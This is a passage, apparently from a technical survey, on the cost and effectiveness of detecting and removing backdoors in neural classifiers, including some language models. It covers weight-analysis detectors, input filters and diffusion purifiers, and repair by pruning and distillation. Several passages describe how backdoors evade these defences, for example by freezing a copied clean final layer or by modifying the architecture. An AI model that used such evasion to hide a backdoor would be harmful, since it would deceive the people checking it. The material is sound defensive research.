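Finding good settings took far longer. For round 1, Bajcsy and Majurski tried 31 configurations on 1,000 labelled models. This took 254 hours, enough time to check about 15,000 models at 60 seconds each. For round 2, they tried 20 configurations on 1,104 models in 165 hours. These times exclude training the labelled models, which TrojAI supplied. The accuracy for round 1 is probably optimistic, because it averages the results of the best configuration for each architecture, chosen using the same models. Round 2 had 22 architectures, and so only about 50 models for each, which would make such a choice more subject to chance.

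### Inspecting only the final layer

The fastest detectors read only a classifier's last layer, which has a row of weights *w* and a bias *b* for each class. If *f*(*x*) stands for the features that the earlier layers compute from an input, the score of class *i* is

score*i* = *w*i·*f*(*x*) + *b*i

A backdoor works only if the target class gets the highest score on triggered inputs, so poisoned training tends to increase that class's weights, its bias or both. DQ, an earlier detector, looks for a class whose average weight is unusually high. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that DQ misses many backdoors, because some mainly raise the bias or change the spread of the weights.

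The DFBScanner detector computes 12 measures for each class, including the mean and variance of its weights, its bias, and how much the direction of its weight row differs from the others. It also rescales each measure in four ways and adds two combined measures, for a total of 12 × 5 + 2 = 62 indicators. It averages a selection of these into one score per class, then compares the list of scores with the average list for clean models and flags the suspect model if the two differ too much. The class with the highest score is the presumed target.

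Yu and colleagues compared detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers with 10 to 200 classes. DFBScanner and DQ ran on a CPU, and the others used GPUs.

| Detector | Average time per model | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | 13,402 s | 43.7% | 12.9% |
| DF-TND | 9,970 s | 22.4% | 10.5% |
| BARBIE | 6,108 s | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| FreeEagle | 598 s | 37.9% | 12.4% |
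| MM-BD | 456 s | 38.7% | 21.4% |
| DQ | 0.00023 s | 64.1% | 11.4% |
| DFBScanner | 0.00106 s | 97.2% | 1.0% |

The FeatureRE and DF-TND times on the datasets with more classes are for scanning every class, although the researchers searched only the presumed target class to save time. They also tested Neural Cleanse, which would have needed more than 24 hours per model for 200 classes. They report that its overall detection rate was 45.3%, but their results for the separate datasets imply about 58%. All the times exclude loading the model, which may well take longer than DFBScanner's check.

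The false-alarm rate of 1.0% is based on only two wrongly flagged clean models. On a larger set of 382 clean models, DFBScanner flagged 16, or 4.2%. At that rate, screening 10,000 clean models would produce about 420 false alarms, rather than the 95 implied by the smaller test. Detection also varied with the architecture. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner detected all the backdoored ResNet18 models but only 66% of those using a small network with six convolutional and two dense layers. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks with several dense layers at the end spread the anomaly across those layers.

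The researchers call DFBScanner data-free because it needs no images to check a model, but it does need reference models to choose the indicators and threshold and to calculate the average clean scores. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, an average of 57 for each combination of dataset and architecture. They trained each CIFAR-10 model for 100 epochs, which takes 15 million forward-pass equivalents. If all 1,024 models took that much, training them would take 15.4 billion. The reference models don't have to cover every attack. When the researchers left out half of the attacks, detection fell by no more than about two percentage points.

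Another version of the method is for defenders who have no reference models for setting the threshold. It compares a batch of downloaded models with one another and flags the outliers. With three backdoored models among the clean ones for each combination, it found 51 of 54 and flagged no clean models. This works only if the batch contains many models with the same architecture and task, most of them clean.

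An attacker can evade DFBScanner by copying the last layer from a clean model and freezing it while training the backdoor into the earlier layers. This reduced detection to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. It also lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3, but most of the backdoor's effect remained.

### Who supplies the reference models

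In TrojAI, the organisers trained and labelled the reference models, so detectors' running times exclude that computation. Reese and colleagues call the need for a large and varied training set a primary drawback of weight analysis. The programme gradually released fewer training models to make the task more realistic. In some later rounds, teams received only one clean and one backdoored model, far fewer than the 50 the linear method usually uses.

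Someone who downloads a single classifier, probably to avoid training one, would have to train dozens like it to check it for a backdoor. A large repository can reuse its reference models across many uploads, but covering the 22 architectures of round 2 with 50 reference models each would require training 1,100 models for one task.

Reference models take less computation to produce when the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because they can be fine-tuned from the same public model instead of trained from scratch. The resulting models stay close to their common starting point, so their changes are easier to compare. Khilar's method of recovering trigger tokens from fine-tuning weights relies on the same comparison. According to Reese and colleagues, training from scratch makes weight analysis much harder, and TrojAI trained its models that way where it could. But all its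 rounds on large language models used fine-tuning because even the smaller models were too expensive to train from scratch.

A backdoor's signal is also harder to find in a larger network. In a small network, a backdoor requires noticeable changes to individual weights, but in a large one many tiny changes can add up to the same effect. A network with far more capacity than its task requires also has many redundant weights, and their ordinary variation can hide the changes. When the ICSI team kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed, detection became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues advise caution about this result, because the architectures also differed and larger models yield more features, which makes overfitting more likely. Similarly, Huster and colleagues' method worked better on round 9's simpler question-answering networks, Electra and DistilBERT, than on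 RoBERTa.

DFBScanner's results point the other way, since it performed worst on a small network and detected 96.8% of backdoors in vision transformers with 200 classes. It examines only the last layer, so spare capacity in earlier layers may affect it less. That advantage may not carry over to models that write text, because their last layer has a row for every token in the vocabulary and an attacker may want a whole sentence instead of one class. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew.

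Larger networks also make set-up more computationally demanding, because each reference model takes more computation to train and a classifier that uses more features needs more reference models to learn from. If a network ten times as large takes ten times as much computation to train and the classifier needs twice as many reference models, set-up takes twenty times as much computation, even if checking a model still takes only milliseconds.

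## Filtering inputs with repeated queries and auxiliary networks

A defender who can't tell whether a trained model has a backdoor can still filter the inputs it receives. The filter can either reject suspicious inputs or purify them by destroying any trigger. The choice depends partly on whether the system can wait for another input. A bank can refuse a suspicious photograph and ask for a new one, but a self-driving car approaching a road sign needs an answer at once.

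Filters that reject inputs usually send the suspect model several altered copies of each input, so most of the computation they add comes from extra forward passes. Purifiers usually need an auxiliary network, which adds computation during set-up if the defender has to train it.

### Blending each input with clean images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) filters inputs by exploiting the fact that a good trigger works on almost any image. It makes *N* copies of each input and blends each copy with a different clean image, chosen at random. Blending an ordinary handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3 or a 0 changes the model's prediction, but if the 8 carries a trigger whose target class is 7, the model classifies nearly every blend as a 7.

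STRIP measures this with entropy. If *y*(*n*, *i*) is the probability that the model gives to class *i* for copy *n*, the score of an input is

*H* = −(1/*N*) × sum over copies *n* and classes *i* of *y*(*n*, *i*)·log₂ *y*(*n*, *i*)

The score is close to 0 if the model is certain about every blended copy, and STRIP flags inputs whose score is below a threshold. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not how much its predictions differ between copies. Clean inputs would therefore also score low if the model confidently assigned each copy to a different class.

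The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. They choose a false rejection rate, the share of clean inputs that the filter may wrongly flag. They then score a sample of clean images, fit a normal distribution to the scores, and place the threshold so that the chosen share of the distribution falls below it. Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, with *N* = 100 and a false rejection rate of 1%. STRIP's false acceptance rate, the share of triggered images it missed, was 0% in the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign tests and 1.85% for a small square on handwritten digits.

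Each copy needs its own forward pass, so the computation for one input is

cost per input = 1 + *N*

With *N* = 100, the model does 101 times as much work as it would without the filter. Fewer copies are often enough. Gao and colleagues suggest raising *N* until the spread of the clean scores stops changing much, and they found that ten copies separated clean and triggered traffic-sign inputs perfectly. With ten copies, the filter can process 1.5 million inputs before it has used as much computation as the CIFAR-10 training run, compared with 150,000 inputs with 100 copies.

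They timed the ten-copy version on a Tesla K80 GPU. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds. Making the copies added 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them added 6.025, for a total of about 10.8 milliseconds per input. The filter multiplied the computation by 11 but the time by only 2.3, because the GPU classified the copies together. The network had only about 277,000 parameters. A larger one could use the GPU's full capacity on a single input, and the time would then rise more nearly in proportion to the computation.

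STRIP doesn't reconstruct the trigger, so it can handle triggers that defeat Neural Cleanse. In one test, it again separated clean and triggered inputs perfectly when the trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty covering the whole image. It has more difficulty with backdoors that work only on some classes. Gao and colleagues trained a model to classify images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as horses when they carried the trigger. The attack succeeded on 98% of images from those classes but on fewer than 20% of images of ships and trucks. Blending a triggered image with a ship may therefore stop the trigger from working, making the score look more like a clean input's. The researchers conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against such backdoors unless the defender has examples of triggered inputs.

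An attacker who changes the network's architecture as well as its weights may also escape detection. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes such an attack, tested on 20 images with and without the trigger. STRIP gave both sets very similar scores and flagged none of the images.

### Scaling pixels and adding noise

STRIP needs clean images to blend and a probability for every class. *SCALE-UP* (2023) needs neither. It multiplies the pixel values of the input by several factors and checks whether the predicted label stays the same:

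consistency = (scaled copies with the original label) ÷ (all scaled copies)

A triggered image tends to keep its predicted label when scaled, so the filter treats high consistency across scaled copies as suspicious. Checking *k* copies adds *k* forward passes. One version uses no clean data, and another uses a few clean images from each class. The filter needs only predicted labels, so it also works with interfaces that hide the model's probabilities.

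*An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)* (Liu, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022) describes TrojDef, which makes *m* copies of an input and adds random noise to a square of random size and position in each. TrojDef then records the share of copies that receive the most common label, *p*₁, and the share that receive the second most common, *p*₂. A large gap between the two shares suggests that the input contains a trigger.

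Liu and colleagues prove that the gap identifies triggered inputs perfectly under idealised conditions. They assume that the trigger produces the target class on any background and that the noise makes the background look like a random training image. The label of a triggered input then never changes, so its gap is 1. A clean input can't have a gap of 1, because the model would have to give every training image the same label. The proof also requires infinitely many copies and knowledge of how the training data are distributed.

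In practice, TrojDef makes several adjustments. It adds noise only to the blue channel, which affects triggers less than noise in red or green, and adds less noise to bright images. It then converts the gap to a score

*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* = α·[(*p*₁ − *p*₂)·σ − β]

Here σ is the noise strength, and the defender tunes α and β on clean images. This stretches the range in which clean and triggered inputs overlap, so the exact threshold matters less.

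The table shows the share of triggered inputs that each filter missed in Liu and colleagues' tests, with both filters set to reject 1% of clean inputs.

| Model and data | Trigger | STRIP | TrojDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network supplied by STRIP's developers, digits | Heart | 0.1% | 0% |
| Same design, trained for 20 epochs, digits | Heart | 17.05% | 0% |
| TrojDef's own network, traffic signs | Each of four triggers | 100% | 0–0.05% |
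| Pre-trained ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Bottle | 24.5% | 19.5% |
| Pre-trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | Face | 80.15% | 51.5% |

STRIP failed completely on traffic signs, although its developers had reported a perfect result on the same dataset. The threshold may partly explain the difference. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, STRIP caught every triggered input at a false rejection rate of 1% and none at 0.75%. A normal distribution fitted to the clean scores can put the threshold below zero, and STRIP then flags nothing because entropy can't be negative. Gao and colleagues had run into this problem with digits at a very low false rejection rate. It is more likely with a confident model, whose clean scores are already close to zero.

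TrojDef also did much worse on the pre-trained ImageNet model. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models are robust enough to classify clean images consistently despite the noise. Even without any defence, the attack in this test succeeded on only 28% of triggered images.

TrojDef takes *m* times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. As with STRIP, the copies can run in parallel to limit the wait, but customers still pay for every query.

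### Cutting out the trigger and repainting the image

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) proposed *Februus*, which purifies inputs for systems that can't discard them. It removes the part of the image that most influences the prediction and repaints the gap.

Februus finds that part with GradCAM, a method for explaining the predictions of image classifiers. GradCAM runs the image through the model and computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each feature map, the grid of values that one filter in the last convolutional layer produces. It averages each map's gradients to give the map a weight, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps the positive values. The result is a heatmap of the regions that support the prediction. On a triggered image, the brightest region is usually the trigger. Februus covers everything above a chosen brightness in the heatmap with a box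 of neutral colour.

Covering part of the image can lower accuracy by as much as 10%, so a generative network repaints the covered area to match its surroundings. The defender trains this network to fill random holes cut in clean images. Two discriminator networks learn to tell repainted images from real ones, one by checking the whole picture and the other by checking the repaired area. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminators classify as real. The clean images need no labels, which makes them easy to collect.

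Februus runs the classifier twice for each input, once to make the heatmap and once on the repainted image, and runs the generator once in between. The gradients are computed only back to the last convolutional layer, which adds little computation. Doan and colleagues report that Februus reduced attack success rates from 100% to near zero on four datasets, and that it worked on triggers covering up to a quarter of the image. It also worked against backdoors whose triggers affect only inputs from some classes, which STRIP may miss.

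However, Februus needs gradients, so it doesn't work for a customer who can only query the model. It also assumes that the trigger occupies a definite region. An attack such as WaNet warps the whole image, so there is no specific region to cut out.

### Training a network to filter every image

*Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, 2022) presents two purifiers that don't need to locate the trigger. Both pass the whole image *x* through a filter network, and the classifier receives the cleaned version *x*° instead of *x*.

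The variational filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. The defender trains it to minimise

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*°) + λ₁·‖*x*° − *x*‖ + λ₂·*D*

The first term falls as the classifier gives the cleaned image's correct label *y* a higher probability, and the second falls as the cleaned image gets closer to the original. *D* measures how far the distribution of codes is from standard random noise. A code that carries a lot of information about the image makes *D* large, so the network learns to discard details that classification doesn't need, which the defender hopes include the trigger.

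The adversarial filter trains against artificial triggers. A second network, the generator, produces a mask and pattern for a randomly chosen target class, as in Neural Cleanse, and is trained to make the classifier predict that class even after filtering. The filter learns to restore the correct label. During training, the generator tended to produce ever larger triggers, which made the filter's task too hard, so Do and colleagues had to limit the size of the triggers.

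Both methods need gradients through the classifier during training, so they require white-box access even though the finished filter only sits in front of the model. They also need a fairly large set of labelled clean images. Do and colleagues used 70% of each dataset's test images (7,000 for CIFAR-10), but they report that the filters also work well with less data.

Suppose the defender trains the variational filter for 100 epochs on those 7,000 images. Computing gradients through the classifier would take up to 2.1 million forward-pass equivalents, or 14% of the CIFAR-10 training run, and training the filter would add to this. The adversarial filter would take more computation, because each step involves both artificial triggers and real images.

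Filtering every image can cause errors on clean ones. To reduce these errors, Do and colleagues added a step called filtering-then-contrasting. The classifier labels both the original image and the filtered one. If the labels agree, the system returns the original label, and if they differ, it rejects the input. Suppose a filter changes the label of 4% of clean images, always from right to wrong. Used alone, it would lower accuracy by 4 percentage points. With the extra step, the system would reject those images instead of misclassifying them. However, rejecting an image does not help a self-driving car, which has to act even without a label.

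| Defence | Networks to train | Training data | Added to each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Februus | Generator and two discriminators | Clean images without labels | Heatmap, one generator pass, one classifier pass |
| Variational filter | Autoencoder | Labelled clean images | One filter pass |
| Adversarial filter | Filter and trigger generator | Labelled clean images | One filter pass |
| Either filter with contrasting | As above | As above | One filter pass, one classifier pass |

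Text needs different methods because a program can't blend two sentences the way it blends two images. Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words and checking whether the prediction changes, since most replacements would leave the trigger intact. A defender with white-box access could also place small trained filters between a language model's layers to compress the values that pass through and discard information the model doesn't need for ordinary text.

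Such filters could be small. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers that each output 4,096 values per token. A filter that compresses these to 512 values and expands them again has 2 × 4,096 × 512, or about 4.2 million, parameters. One filter for each layer would add 134 million parameters in total and increase the computation per token by about 2%. Training the filters would take far more computation, because the gradients would have to pass through most of the model.

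### Purification with diffusion models

A defender who can't compute gradients through the classifier can use a purifier that has learned what images look like in general. A diffusion model is an obvious choice because adding noise to an image can break up a trigger, and the model can then remove the noise and fill in plausible detail.

The first half takes almost no computation. If *x*₀ is the original image and *z* is random noise, the noisy image after *t* steps is

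*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ·*x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ)·*z*

The number *a*ₜ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as *t* increases, so one calculation can produce any amount of noise. Removing the noise is much slower. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the current image and the program removes a small part of it. The result is the input to the next step. The computation is therefore

cost per image = (number of steps) × (one pass through the denoising network)

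Unlike STRIP's passes, the steps for one image can't run in parallel.

ZIP, a purifier from 2023, blurs the image or applies a similar transformation, then uses a diffusion model to restore it. SampDetox, from 2024, adds light noise to the whole image to destroy faint triggers, and stronger noise where it detects what may be a visible one. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ZIP uses 1,000 denoising steps and SampDetox uses 140.

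Suppose one pass through the denoising network takes ten times as much computation as one through the classifier. Purifying an image would then take the equivalent of 10,000 classifier forward passes with 1,000 denoising steps, or 1,400 with 140 steps. With 1,000 steps, purifying 1,500 images would take as much computation as the CIFAR-10 training run. *Mask and Restore* (2023) reports results for an older diffusion purifier on only 500 test images because sampling was so slow.

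### Replacing diffusion with a single pass

Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, looked for a way to damage triggers with less computation. They compared ten pairs of transformations, such as rotating an image and rotating it back, on five attacks. Shrinking and then enlarging the image reduced the attack success rate most. Lite-BD therefore shrinks each image by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which fills in detail based on the natural images it was trained on. Triggers are usually unlike anything in those images, so the network tends not to restore them. The defender can download the network instead of training it.

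Lite-BD then compares the model's predictions for the original and restored images. If they differ, it keeps the new prediction, on the assumption that restoring the image broke a trigger. If they agree, it divides the image into frequency bands, from broad gradients to fine texture, and removes one band at a time, querying the model again for each version. If removing a band changes the label, Lite-BD uses that version of the image. If no version changes the label, it treats the image as clean and returns the original. Filtering-then-contrasting also compares labels before and after altering the image, but it rejects the input when they differ, whereas Lite-BD keeps the altered image's label.

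Miah and Bi compared the purifiers on CIFAR-10, averaging over ten attacks. The Lite-BD figures are for the version that uses Real-ESRGAN, a super-resolution network.

| Defence | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| Lite-BD | 0.05 s | 88.2% | 7.2% |
| ZIP | 1.70 s | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| SampDetox | 6.17 s | 77.9% | 29.4% |

Lite-BD was about 30 times as fast as ZIP and more than 100 times as fast as SampDetox, and it blocked more attacks than either. One of the ten attacks, which used a patch of 6 × 6 pixels as its trigger, still succeeded at least 98% of the time against both ZIP and SampDetox. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion models may have reconstructed the patch along with the rest of the image.

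The average of 0.05 seconds probably underestimates the time per image in ordinary traffic. Most triggered images need only the first stage, and Lite-BD took about 0.02 seconds per image for several attacks of this kind. Two attacks that needed the second stage took 0.11 and 0.12 seconds. A clean image normally keeps its label throughout, so it goes through both stages and should also take about 0.12 seconds, which is still much faster than ZIP.

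### BDFirewall and its speedup

BDFirewall uses a different method for each of three kinds of trigger:

- For patches that replace part of the image, one network marks the areas that look natural, and another repaints the rest.
- For patterns blended faintly over the whole image, a network learns to treat the ordinary picture as noise and recover the pattern beneath it. The program then subtracts this pattern from the image.
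- For triggers too subtle to see, such as tiny warps, the program adds light noise and removes it with 20 diffusion steps.

The order of the stages matters because noise blurs the sharp edges that reveal patches. When Li and colleagues ran the noise stage first, the success rate of a simple patch attack rose from 2% to at least 25%.

BDFirewall never queries the model, so it suits customers who pay for each query, but it takes considerable work to set up. The defender has to train the networks for the first two stages on clean images with artificial patches and blended patterns added, and also needs a diffusion model. For their main tests on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained these networks on the same dataset. When they instead used CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, clean accuracy fell by a further 5.3 percentage points on average.

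The paper claims a speedup of "up to 111×", and these are the measured times:

| Images processed together | ZIP | SampDetox | BDFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 s | 0.40 s | 0.12 s |
| 64 | 39.68 s | 118.77 s | 0.65 s |
| 128 | 80.50 s | 238.48 s | 0.81 s |

The 111-fold speedup is relative to ZIP with 128 images, but the times in the table give a factor of 99. For a single image, which matters more to someone waiting for an answer, BDFirewall was about three times as fast as SampDetox. Li and colleagues also claim a 294-fold speedup over SampDetox for 128 images. But SampDetox took 0.40 seconds for a single image, so it could have processed all 128 one at a time in 51 seconds, which is 63 times as long as BDFirewall took. BDFirewall was still about 30 times slower than prediction without a filter.

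The 20 diffusion steps take up most of the defense's running time. Li and colleagues also tried a faster sampling method with fewer steps on batches of 64 images. The table gives the time and the share of triggered images that the model classified correctly after purification, for simple patch and blended sine wave triggers.

| Denoising steps | Time for 64 images | Correct, patch | Correct, sine wave |
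|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 s | 84.7% | 74.7% |
| 5 | 0.29 s | 81.8% | 55.1% |
| 1 | 0.08 s | 44.2% | 28.7% |
| 0 (noise only) | 0.02 s | 29.9% | 15.5% |

Without the denoising, BDFirewall would take 3% as long, but the remaining noise would ruin most of the predictions. Five denoising steps would be a reasonable compromise for patches but not for the sine wave.

The two studies disagree about the older purifiers, ZIP and SampDetox. Miah and Bi found ZIP faster, while Li and colleagues found it 19 times slower than SampDetox for one image and three times faster for a batch. ZIP's software packs 64 small images into one large picture and purifies them together, so its time per image depends heavily on how many arrive at once. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged over the attacks was about 77% with ZIP and 86% with SampDetox, almost the reverse of Miah and Bi's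 results. This may partly be because Li and colleagues ran ZIP with a general diffusion model from OpenAI, whereas Miah and Bi say that both purifiers used models trained on the test datasets. Each team also set up the competing methods that it compared with its own.

BDFirewall fails when the trigger is a natural part of the picture. Li and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model misclassify green cars, and the filter had nothing to remove because a green car is an ordinary car.

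### Sparse recovery on dedicated hardware

Another way to reduce waiting time is to choose a filter whose arithmetic suits a special-purpose circuit. Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues took this approach in *CLEANN* (2020), a defence for small devices that run their own networks. It uses sparse recovery, which describes a signal as a combination of a few patterns from a fixed collection, called a dictionary. If the columns of *D* are the patterns and *s* lists how much of each one to use, the task is to find

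the *s* that minimises ‖*x* − *D*·*s*‖², with at most *k* non-zero entries

The defender learns the dictionary from clean, unlabeled data. A few of its patterns reproduce ordinary content well but fit a trigger badly, so the reconstruction tends to leave the trigger out. A large reconstruction error shows that the input contained something unusual. Learning the dictionary is the main set-up work, and the model needs no retraining.

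Once deployed, the filter mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, which a dedicated circuit can do quickly and with little energy. CLEANN therefore designs the algorithm and its hardware together. This approach is easier to justify for a manufacturer that builds the same circuit into thousands of cameras than for someone protecting a single model on a rented server.

### What filtering costs on clean inputs

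Triggered inputs are presumably rare, so nearly all the inputs a filter checks are clean. Suppose a service receives a million inputs and 100 of them carry a trigger. A filter with a false rejection rate of 1% would reject about 10,000 clean inputs and catch at most 100 triggered ones, so at most 1% of its alarms would be correct. If staff have to review each alarm, their time could easily cost more than the extra forward passes.

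With a purifier, the model classifies every input, but some of the classifications are wrong. Lite-BD lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.1 percentage points, or about 51,000 more errors per million inputs. If 100 of those inputs were attacks, it would stop about 93. That could be worthwhile if each attack unlocked a door and each ordinary error only mislabelled a photograph, but not if both did similar harm.

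The loss of accuracy also depends on the images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Lite-BD lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 73.4%, while ZIP lowered it to 86.7%. On traffic signs, ZIP left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 92.9% and Lite-BD lowered it to 82.6%, but attacks still succeeded 38% of the time with ZIP and 20% with Lite-BD. Miah and Bi found that shrinking images less preserved more of their content but also let more triggers survive. A defender therefore has to measure the loss on their own clean data before choosing a setting.

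The delay affects every input too. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 30 centimetres in the 10.8 milliseconds that STRIP and the prediction took together. It covers 3 metres in the 0.12 seconds that Lite-BD probably needs for a clean image, 47 metres in ZIP's 1.70 seconds and 171 metres in SampDetox's 6.17 seconds. The researchers measured these times on different hardware, but the diffusion purifiers would have to run many times faster on a better GPU before a car could use them to read a road sign.

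## Retraining, fine-tuning and pruning

An input filter leaves the backdoor in the model, so the defender goes on paying for every input. Removing the backdoor would end that expense. Researchers often call this retraining, but they use the word for three different things:

- Training again from scratch discards the suspect weights and starts over with trusted data.
- Defended training starts from data that may contain poison and changes the procedure so that the model doesn't learn the backdoor.
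- Repair keeps the finished model and adjusts its weights with a small clean dataset.

The table compares them at CIFAR-10 scale. The second and third rows show two kinds of defended training, with their figures explained below.

| Method | Data | Forward-pass equivalents | Compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch, 100 epochs | 50,000 trusted images | 15 million | 1 |
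| Decoupled training | 50,000 suspect images | 45–180 million | 3–12 times |
| Training, filtering and training again | 50,000 suspect images | 25.7 million | 1.7 times |
| Repair, 100 epochs | 2,500 clean images | 750,000 | 5% |
| Repair, 10 epochs | 2,500 clean images | 75,000 | 0.5% |

Retraining from scratch is the most reliable of the three methods, if the defender also trusts the software and any pre-trained weights the new model starts from. Customers who outsourced the training still have the training data, but most people who download a checkpoint don't, and 2,500 images are too few to train a good CIFAR-10 model from scratch. Fine-tuning and pruning take so little computation because the suspect weights already encode most of what the task requires.

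Feature Grinding, a repair method for image classifiers, takes at most 6% of the original training time, according to its developers. For the CIFAR-10 run, that would be up to 900,000 forward-pass equivalents, or 12 times as much compute as ten epochs on 2,500 images. This percentage depends on the length of the original training as well as the repair. If the model had trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, the same repair would take 3% of the training time.

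### Pruning before fine-tuning

A backdoor often occupies neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, so fine-pruning can remove those neurons without harming ordinary predictions. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy falls below a chosen threshold.

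Liu and colleagues observed three phases of pruning. The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so accuracy and the attack success rate don't change. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them lowers the attack success rate. The remaining neurons respond to clean inputs, so accuracy starts to drop and the pruning ends.

Fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on clean data, can miss the inactive neurons when used alone. A neuron whose output is zero on every clean image receives no gradient from those images, so its weights don't change. Pruning alone can't remove a backdoor without damaging the ordinary task if both rely on the same neurons, as in an attack that Liu and colleagues designed. Fine-tuning does change those shared neurons, because they are active on clean images. In the best case, combining pruning with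 fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

Pruning can take more computation than fine-tuning. The last convolutional layer of the speech-recognition network in these tests has 256 filters. Measuring accuracy on 2,500 examples after removing each one would take up to 640,000 forward passes, while ten epochs of fine-tuning take the equivalent of 75,000. Saving the outputs of the earlier layers, which pruning doesn't change, and rerunning only the end of the network avoids most of this computation.

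### Unlearning, distillation and adversarial repair

A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can train the model to ignore it. In this method, called unlearning, the defender adds the trigger to some of the clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. This takes no more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, but finding the trigger takes far more. Under the assumptions used earlier, Neural Cleanse would use about 1.5 million forward-pass equivalents to search for the trigger in a CIFAR-10 model, 20 times as many as the fine-tuning.

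Other repairs work without a trigger. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) describes a method, NAD, that uses two copies of the suspect model. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean data to serve as the teacher. The other copy, the student, then learns to classify the clean images while concentrating on the same parts of each image as the teacher. The student minimises

loss = classification error + β × sum over layers of ‖*A*teacher − *A*student‖

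Here *A* is an attention map, which shows how strongly a layer responds at each point of the image, and β is the weight given to matching the maps. If the teacher responds less strongly to the trigger than it did before, the student should learn to do the same. Reese and colleagues say this kind of distillation needs 5% of the clean training data.

In its developers' tests, NAD was far more effective than fine-tuning or pruning. A year later, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD left a non-negligible attack success rate and lowered clean accuracy. Their method also matches the relations between attention maps from different layers.

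*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) introduced adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which looks for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. Small changes to the weights of a backdoored model can activate the backdoor even when the input carries no trigger. ANP gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 and chooses the values that minimise

α × *L*(*m*) + (1 − α) × max over δ of *L*(*m* + δ)

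*L* is the error on clean images, *m* is the list of mask values, and δ is the most harmful change to the neurons within a fixed limit. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second lowers the masks of neurons that cause errors when δ changes them. The defender then removes the neurons with the lowest mask values. Each step needs one gradient computation to find δ and two to adjust the masks, so it takes about three times the computation of a fine-tuning step.

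Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) disturbs the images instead of the neurons. It solves

min over θ of max over δ of the average of ℓ(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*)

In the inner problem, I-BAU looks for a single faint pattern δ that makes the model misclassify as many clean images as possible. In the outer problem, it adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the images their correct labels *y* despite the pattern. The best pattern changes whenever the weights do, so I-BAU computes an extra correction. The inner search replaces a separate trigger search and needs no loop over classes, but I-BAU has to repeat it as the weights change.

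The TrojAI programme produced further variants. Selective amnesia (SEAM) trains the model on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both the ordinary task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the ordinary task with correct labels. MergeGuard simplifies and merges dense layers, which removes neurons the backdoor may use and makes the model up to 15% smaller. Reese and colleagues report that MergeGuard was up to 17.7 times as fast as the slowest method in the comparison.

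In the next table, every repair uses 2,500 clean images and makes ten passes over them. The I-BAU figure is based on an assumed ten gradient computations per image in each pass. The figures are illustrative, because each method has its own recommended settings.

| Repair | Work | Forward-pass equivalents | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One gradient step per image and pass | 75,000 | 0.5% |
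| SEAM | Ten passes to forget, ten to relearn | 150,000 | 1% |
| NAD | Fine-tuning of the teacher, then of the student with the teacher's maps | 175,000 | 1.2% |
| ANP | Three gradient computations per image and pass | 225,000 | 1.5% |
| Fine-pruning | Up to 256 accuracy tests, then fine-tuning | 715,000 | 4.8% |
| I-BAU | Ten gradient computations per image and pass | 750,000 | 5% |
| Unlearning | Trigger search, then fine-tuning | 1.58 million | 10.5% |

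The most demanding repair takes 21 times as much computation as the least demanding, but all of them take far less than training the model again. For a small classifier, the choice of repair should depend mainly on how well each one works.

### What repair does to a healthy model

Researchers usually measure the harm a repair does by comparing a backdoored model's accuracy before and after it. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue that this confuses the effect of removing a backdoor with the effect the method has on any model. For each backdoored CIFAR-10 model they trained a twin with the same recipe but at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. They then applied the same repair to both. The twin's loss is

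tare = twin's accuracy before repair − twin's accuracy after repair

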